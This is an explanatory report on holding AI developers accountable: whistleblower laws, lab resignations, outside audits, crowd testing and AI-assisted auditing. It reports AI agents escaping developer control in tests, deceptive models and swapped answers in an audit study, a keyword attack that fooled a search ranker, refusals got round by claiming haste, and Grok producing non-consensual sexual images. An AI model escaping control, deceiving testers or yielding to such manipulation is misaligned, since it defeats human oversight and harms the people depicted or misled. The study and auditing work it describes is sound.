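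SB 53 gives the state some information about this stage by requiring developers to send it confidential risk summaries and incident reports. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An attack that steals data but hurts nobody may not count. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that the costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also that such safeguards may be necessary.

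Less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It said it had paused some internal work with the model until it could install stronger security. Outsiders knew about the pause only because OpenAI announced it, and they could not check what had stopped or when it resumed unless an employee told them.

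## What can insiders reveal, and what protects them?

Employees of an AI company can see training runs, failed tests and internal uses of a model that outsiders might never hear about. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of AI agents escaping its control during tests but admitted more than 80 to investigators.

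The state had trouble learning more than the total. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, a government that can legally demand documents still knows less than some of OpenAI's engineers. One of those engineers could tell investigators which documents to ask for, or could have warned them before the attack.

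Insiders can help to detect an abuse and to verify it, since a company will find it hard to deny its own test logs. But they have more to lose than a neighbour with a camera, because their employer controls their salary and often much of their savings, in the form of shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and would release most former employees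 from the promise.

OpenAI probably gave in quickly because the terms were in writing, so nobody had to take Kokotajlo's word for them. The terms also alarmed current employees, whom the company needed to keep, and it could drop the terms without losing much. A whistleblower who says a model is unsafe has a much harder case to prove and is asking the company to give up more.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after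 other routes had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

The letter didn't reveal a specific danger, but it helped make the silence of AI employees a political issue. That year, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's agreements, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which his office published when he later proposed a federal law.

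### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

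Coxon's post contained a judgment but no internal documents. The most informative disclosure may have been the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Because the current employee in charge of this work had confirmed Coxon's main point, the company could not easily dismiss Coxon as someone with a grudge.

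Coxon's resignation drew lawmakers' attention, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Four days after the resignation, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Coxon, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people and contributed to his decision to leave.

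David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company soon afterwards. The Midas Project had used reports of this kind as evidence against OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) described an essay Robinson published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies were not being careful enough and that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next too quickly to take proper care. He objected in particular to the company's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

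OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures, and no specific change seems to have followed from Robinson's essay. The Attorney General made a similar argument about OpenAI's culture in November, and the complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. But the complaint's most specific claims concern the attack and what OpenAI told investigators, so the employees' statements seem to have supported the case more than prompted it.

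People who resign can speak more freely, but they lose their access. Neither Coxon nor Robinson can see what happens in the next test. Someone who stays can keep reporting, but can be fired.

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records. Balesni and Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with outside groups, and Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was dismissed over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

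OpenAI told CBS News its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it parted ways with had mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that these violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

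Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The three researchers said the dismissals had already made their former colleagues more afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI acted properly, because employees who don't know the reasons for the dismissals may assume they were punishment for speaking out.

### Who is protected, and for saying what?

The main laws differ in whom they protect, which dangers they cover, who may receive a report and what remedies they offer after retaliation. The US federal protections in the table are still only a proposal.

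| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | The Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | A lawsuit, court orders, legal costs |
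| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | A lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| European Union, AI Act and whistleblower directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, in some cases the public | National courts, where the employer must disprove retaliation |
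| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | A Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |

**California.** Under SB 53, any employee has some protection for reporting a breach of the law, but only "covered employees", the group in the table, are protected when they report catastrophic risks that break no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear exactly who belongs to this group. For example, an engineer who maintains the test computers might notice a dangerous fault but have no official responsibility for safety.

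Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's AI bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who was eligible.

SB 53 sets a high threshold. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and all the harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight.

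Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI had noticed in June 2026 that the models' test environment was not properly isolated. The attack that followed was the kind of incident SB 53 covers, but by Hugging Face's account the intruders reached five customer datasets, a harm far below the law's threshold of 50 injuries. To be protected, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that something far worse could happen. It might have been safer to report that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, which would also breach SB 53. The employee would have needed reasonable grounds for that claim, but would not have had to be right.

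SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who reported every month and brief officers and directors at least every three months, except any whom the report accuses (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). Employers must remind staff of their rights in writing every year (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). These rules partly meet the demands of the 2024 letter, but reports go to the company's own leadership rather than to an independent organisation.

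SB 53's list of permitted recipients, which FindLaw reproduces, does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Even if the three dismissed researchers were right about OpenAI's motives, the law would not clearly have protected their conversations with METR.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in one important way: it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when they are neither illegal nor catastrophic. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Employees will then be able to check their employer's conduct against more legal duties.

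In September 2026, nine days after Coxon resigned, FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James was asking AI workers for information, which they can submit anonymously through her office's secure portal. James did not name a company. Her office can already act on fraud, hacking and poor data security, so it has some power to act on what it receives before the RAISE Act takes effect.

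**The European Union.** The AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool that lets it ask anonymous sources follow-up questions.

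A worker in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe. But the directive works through the employment laws and courts of EU countries, which would probably be little help to someone with an American contract. Most frontier AI developers employ most of their researchers outside the EU, so many insiders could report through the European channel but would probably have little protection afterwards.

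Grassley's proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close the gap that the 2024 letter described. The bill defines an "AI violation" to include failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI called this the bill's most important feature because a whistleblower would not need to identify a broken law. Employers could not use contracts or forced arbitration to remove the protections, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

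AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants the bill to forbid employers to discourage reports in any way, including through non-disparagement agreements. Koch, who criticised the federal proposals with Sayidali, founded the group.

The bill has six Senate sponsors from both parties, but it has made little progress since they introduced it in May 2025. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists nothing after the bill's referral to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still waiting for a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August. They also mentioned a draft of a wider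 law, the Great American AI Act, that includes whistleblower protections. Any proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Evidence from finance

AI whistleblowing is too new for anyone to measure its effects, but economists have studied corporate fraud for decades. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator (7%). Journalists and industry regulators accounted for 13% each.

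Money seems to have made a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. This applies to much of health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as how easily a nurse or clerk can recognise a false bill.

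These figures cover only frauds that someone discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are discovered, so employees may be keeping quiet about many more than they expose.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act extended whistleblower rewards to securities violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

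When the Dodd–Frank whistleblower programme began, employees of some companies could already earn rewards under state laws, so it changed less at those companies. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used them as a comparison group and found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies by between 12% and 22%. More whistleblowing should by itself increase the number of known frauds, so the fall suggests that the programme deterred fraud, although some companies may have become better at hiding it.

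Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, found that after employees accused their companies of wrongdoing, those companies became less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. His study mostly covers the period before the SEC offered rewards to whistleblowers, so rewards may not be essential to this effect.

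The evidence on what happens to whistleblowers is less encouraging. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The sample consists of famous frauds at large companies, so it leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem. But an engineer deciding whether to report a frontier AI developer would probably think of cases like these.

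Laws against retaliation often fail to protect whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let employees of public companies complain to the Labor Department if their employer punished them for reporting fraud. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that only 3.6% of employees who complained won at the first stage during the law's first three years. Some of the failed complaints were surely weak, but he also blamed officials for reading the law too narrowly. Grassley's bill would also have AI employees complain to the Labor Department first, although they could go to federal court if the department was slow to decide.

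SB 53 and the EU directive are both meant to make retaliation easier to prove. In California, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company may be able to prove this if it has found a genuine breach of its information policy.

Rewards could also encourage people to make false or trivial claims. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that stronger rewards in health care had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied court rulings that made rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more False Claims Act lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, whereas a flood of baseless claims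 would have lowered that share.

Those claimants had to hire a lawyer and file a lawsuit, which discourages people with weak evidence. Sending a tip to the SEC is much easier. The agency received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

None of the four legal regimes in the table pays rewards. An employee of an AI company could receive one from the SEC only if the wrongdoing also broke securities law, for example by misleading investors about safety. Double back pay would probably seem small to someone with millions in equity that a public warning might devalue. Rewards for AI safety reports would also be harder to design than rewards for fraud reports. A court can divide the money from a fraud case, but a warning that prevents an accident may not lead to a fine.

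### Support groups and secure drop boxes

Employees usually need advice before they need a court to protect them. An engineer may not know whether a test result is alarming, whether a confidentiality agreement is enforceable, or which office to contact. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, offers legal help and an encrypted "digital safe" where they can leave information. Such groups reduce the time and risk involved in reporting, which keep people silent in the volunteer's dilemma.

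Secure drop boxes help insiders send files to journalists more safely. Many news organisations use one called SecureDrop. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from, and uploads the files. The system gives the source a random code name to use when reading replies. A journalist then opens the files on a computer that never connects to the internet, which makes them harder for hackers to reach.

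The software can't disguise what is in the files. If four people had access to a test report, the company has only four suspects, and its own records may show which of them printed it. Legal protection is also weakest for disclosures to the press, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill specifically protects.

### Information escrow

Employees who share a concern may each be waiting for someone else to speak first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed letting a person leave an allegation with a trusted intermediary, which keeps it sealed until someone else makes a matching one and then passes both to an authority. They thought this would be especially useful for sexual harassment, where several victims of the same person may not know about each other. Callisto, a nonprofit, later built a matching system for survivors of sexual assault.

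Suppose several engineers know their company skipped a safety test, and each would value getting the problem fixed at 8. A lone report has a 30% chance of success, and the engineer who makes it would lose 5 from likely retaliation. Two matching reports have an 80% chance of success, and each engineer would lose only 2, because the company would find it harder to call both liars.

- An engineer who reports alone can expect 0.3 × 8 − 5 = −2.6, so nobody goes first.
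- An engineer who reports as one of a pair can expect 0.8 × 8 − 2 = 4.4.
- An engineer who uses the escrow can expect 4.4 if a colleague makes a matching report, and loses almost nothing otherwise.

The first engineer might leave an allegation with the escrow in March, and the second might leave one in May without knowing about the earlier one. The escrow then sends both to the regulator. Their match is better evidence than two allegations made after a news story, because neither engineer could have copied the other's public account. Two colleagues could still agree on a false story in private, so the regulator would have to investigate.

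The scheme works much less well when few people know the secret. If each person who knows has a 30% chance of using the escrow, and they decide independently, the chance of at least two allegations is as follows:

| People who know | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 99% |

Harassers often have several victims, each with a separate experience to report. But a skipped test on an unreleased model is a single event that perhaps three people know about. They may describe it so differently that the intermediary doesn't recognise that their reports match. If it does, the company can easily guess which of the three spoke.

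A small group is also easier for the company to trick. A manager who suspects that someone has left an allegation could submit a fake one to try to produce a match and learn who that person is. The intermediary can reduce this risk by checking identities and sending matches only to a lawyer or regulator who keeps the names secret. It can also let people set a date on which their allegation goes out even without a match. This would help with urgent dangers, but anyone whose allegation goes out this way would be reporting alone.

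## Can ordinary users audit AI systems?

Perhaps only three people know that a company skipped a safety test, but once the company releases its chatbot, anyone can check how it responds without an insider's help or the company's permission. Users can't see why the chatbot responds that way, or what it does for other people.

### How an outside audit works

Researchers tested whether landlords discriminated by sending them pairs of testers who were very similar except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and comparing how the landlords treated them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted this method to algorithms in 2014.

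An audit of a program that screens job applicants might have four steps:

1. Collect 200 realistic CVs.
2. Make two copies of each CV and change only the name, so that the copies suggest applicants of different ethnicities.
3. Submit all 400 copies and record each answer, with the date and the version of the program.
4. Compare how often each group gets an interview.

Suppose the program recommends interviews for 120 of the 200 applicants in one group (60%) and 100 of the 200 in the other (50%). Another 200 CVs would give slightly different rates, so part of the 10-point gap could be luck. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n applications, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

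1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here the margin is 9.7 percentage points, so the true gap is probably between 0.3 and 19.7 points, which is barely enough to conclude that the names matter. With only 50 CVs, the margin would be about 19 points and the same gap would be weak evidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many CVs. Comparing the two copies of each CV directly usually gives a more precise answer than this formula.

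A real gap may still be legal. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In this example it is five-sixths. Testers can also mistake chance for bias if they test many features. Someone who tests 20 features that make no difference should expect about one of them to look like bias.

### What crowds notice and what they miss

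Most audits examine high-stakes decisions such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The researchers had an AI model play groups of 20 characters who differed by race, gender identity or political views, and compared the groups' decisions.

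The researchers found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed by more than chance would normally explain. This doesn't show how common such bias is, because they were searching for it and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if no difference appeared. They reran 306 of the scenarios on two other companies' models, and the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for most of the cases. However, all three models used the same character descriptions, which may themselves have contained stereotypes.

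The researchers then paid 500 American adults to compare pairs of these 306 cases and choose which case more urgently needed a review. When different people saw the same pair, they made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But their 8,010 choices together put 36 cases clearly above the rest and 34 clearly below. Randomly shuffled choices produced only about 17 such cases.

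For race and gender, the size of the gap barely influenced these choices. Participants cared more about whether a decision had serious consequences and whether every character in a group behaved identically. They also noticed what the AI's choice implied about people, which the size of the gap alone would not show. In a scenario about a fishing tournament, one participant objected that the AI made Native Americans seem less outgoing than Hispanic people.

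Participants were worse at noticing stereotypes they believed. Female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell, and one participant thought this was realistic. In another case, every non-binary character refused a preprinted name tag and made their own, but the crowd ranked the case 276th out of 306.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people to audit a search engine in three workshops, and they too noticed some problems and missed others. Participants searched Wikipedia for "famous doctor", first with a program that matched keywords and then with an AI model that ranked results by meaning. The AI model got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether the most relevant pages come first, but participants asked why the doctors seemed to be all men and all dead, and noted that most were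 European. They also wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a harmful result, which the score does not cover.

In the last task, the researchers planted a manipulated result. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography. This exploited a known weakness in the AI model and lifted the page from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants accepted the results until the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the AI model's earlier success had made people trust it. An expert who knew about the weakness could have tested for it directly.

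### Giving auditors AI tools

AI tools can help beginners find more faults, but beginners may leave too much of the thinking to the tools. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for instance by getting it to recommend something dangerous. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested attacks, pointed out possible faults and drafted reports. About half used the tools first.

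On average, 4.0% of a student's attacks succeeded without the tools and 14.2% succeeded with them, but 35 of the 71 students had no success either way. The tools also led individual students to try more kinds of attack, though the group as a whole had already tried every kind on the researchers' list without them, which is a reason to have many independent testers.

The fault-finding tool flagged far too many exchanges, reporting a fault in 275 of 310 although only 51 attacks counted as successful. When it reported a fault, the students gave the problem the same label as the tool 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of the 160 machine-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the AI-assisted reports. Such reports signed by 71 people therefore don't amount to 71 independent judgments, and careless reports make extra work for whoever checks them.

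Park and colleagues also interviewed four industry specialists who evaluate AI systems. The specialists wanted to know which attacks the auditors had tried, including those that failed, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the problem. A screenshot of a bad answer doesn't give them either piece of information.

### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photos of women by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

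AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed about 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok's account posted over 11 days. It estimated, with the help of image-classification software, that 65% of the 4.6 million, or about 3 million, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

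The New York Times estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The Times counted only images of women, while CCDH also counted men and children, and the two used different methods to decide which images were sexualised. CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

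CCDH did not examine users' requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. Women who recognised their own photographs told reporters that they had never consented, which was evidence the counts lacked.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. Reuters reporters then gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and told it that the people in them did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the margin of error on that fall is about 17 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance.

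Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's Attorney General began an investigation two days later and soon demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Public anger and the threat of sanctions came within days of each other, so it's hard to tell which led the company to act. The case was also unusually easy for outsiders, because anyone could see the evidence, few people defended the images, and regulators already had laws they could use.

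### Disputing a test of chatbots

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) asked seven chatbots questions from real voters. McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

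Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, a connection meant for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The objection is reasonable, because a chatbot on a company's website usually runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see, and a developer who connects through an API may get the model without it. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Publishing both sets of answers, with the questions and dates, would let others check this.

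The companies also questioned whether NPR's test was realistic. NPR's testers posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for advice on candidates. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the tester claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI said the experiment was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one week in September, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations.

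NPR showed that the refusals were easy to get around, while Anthropic's figure describes how often people try, which an outsider can't measure. September may also be a poor guide to the days before an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that more than 5% of American conversations on the company's website on Election Day were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests such as judicial races.

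Testers can also get very different results by changing the definition of a bad answer. In May, the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to review the data behind that test too.

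The product may change during the test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that in about February 2026, partway through its study, Google's AI began to answer some questions with lists of links instead of written summaries. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that answers can also vary from one user to the next.

Contested audits can still lead to improvements. After the IFPG and NPR tests, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's standing instructions on requests for voting advice. Neither statement shows that the tests prompted the changes. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch claims more direct credit, saying in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election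 misinformation in German.

### What outside testing can't settle

Some faults are visible in an AI system's answers, and finding them mostly takes asking enough questions. To find others, auditors have to look inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the difference by training small AI programs to act as auditors. The researchers varied how many answers each program could collect, how much computing capacity it had, and how much of the model's internal activity it could see.

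The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Outside testing worked well. Collecting more answers and using a larger auditor reduced the error considerably, while seeing inside the model helped little. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is in the model's answers, as in the CV example.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a question with its answer to a different one. The auditor had to tell honest answers from swapped ones. A score of 0.5 was no better than guessing, and 1 was perfect. An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, however many it collected and however much computing capacity it had. Its score rose by roughly 0.2 when it could see the whole model. So users who suspect that a company gives testers specially chosen answers may be unable to prove it from the answers alone.

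The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 examples but no view of the models' internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on the same scale. Seeing one layer raised its score to 0.98, and with one layer and only 100 examples it scored 0.92. But even for auditors with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, and extra access sometimes made performance worse.

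The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial chatbots, though the general lesson probably does. Ordinary users can check whether a chatbot gives wrong voting dates or responds differently to different names, but they would struggle to tell whether it is deceiving them or behaving differently when tested. Companies sometimes give selected evaluators the access needed to investigate such questions, on terms the companies set.

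Users also can't normally read a chatbot's system prompt. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined system prompts from 88 commercial AI products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt told the model never to admit to being an AI. A user might notice the resulting behaviour but couldn't tell whether it came from a deliberate instruction or a flaw in the model.

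Even tests that need no special access can be expensive. Alexander and colleagues stopped adding cases to their atlas when generating more became too expensive. A user with a single subscription would have to stop much sooner.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Auditors often have to do things that look like misuse. The students who tried to make a shopping chatbot give dangerous advice had the researchers' permission, but someone who did the same to a commercial product without permission could be breaking its terms of service. The company could sue or close the person's account, which would end the audit.

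American law offers some protection. Sandvig and other researchers went to court because they feared that creating fake accounts to test websites for discrimination would be a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate that law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. X sued CCDH in 2023 over the group's earlier research into hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. CCDH won at that stage, but a volunteer without a lawyer might have given in after the first legal threat.

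In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue testers who followed rules such as protecting privacy and reporting a vulnerability before publishing it. They would also promise not to suspend those testers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, one proposed solution is to have universities or other independent bodies vouch for testers, but that would be less help to an ordinary user who finds a problem by accident.

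A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law. Creating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even to test a safeguard. Outside groups could therefore count such images after Grok had posted them, but couldn't check in advance whether it would make them without risking prosecution. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorised organisations carry out such tests. Under it, ordinary users could still only report the images after they appeared.

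## Does AI help the watchers more than the watched?

AI tools more than tripled the success rate of students looking for faults in a shopping chatbot. But companies and officials can use AI too, and they usually have more money, data and computing power than the people watching them. Brazil is a good place to see what the watchers can gain, because volunteers there began using AI to check politicians' expenses in 2016.

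### Rosie and the expense claims

Members of Brazil's lower house can claim back the cost of meals, fuel, flights and car hire, up to about $15,000 a month. The house received about 20,000 receipts a month, and its staff checked them by hand. The receipts were public, but few citizens had time to read them.

Three friends with IT skills decided to have software do the reading. They called the program Rosie and the project Operação Serenata de Amor, after a popular Brazilian chocolate. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) reports that 1,286 people donated to the project, enough to pay a team of eight for three months.

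Two people who helped run the project described their method in the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*:

1. They read the rules on what members may claim.
2. They thought of ways to get around each rule.
3. They worked out what trace each trick would leave in the data.
4. They wrote code to look for that trace.

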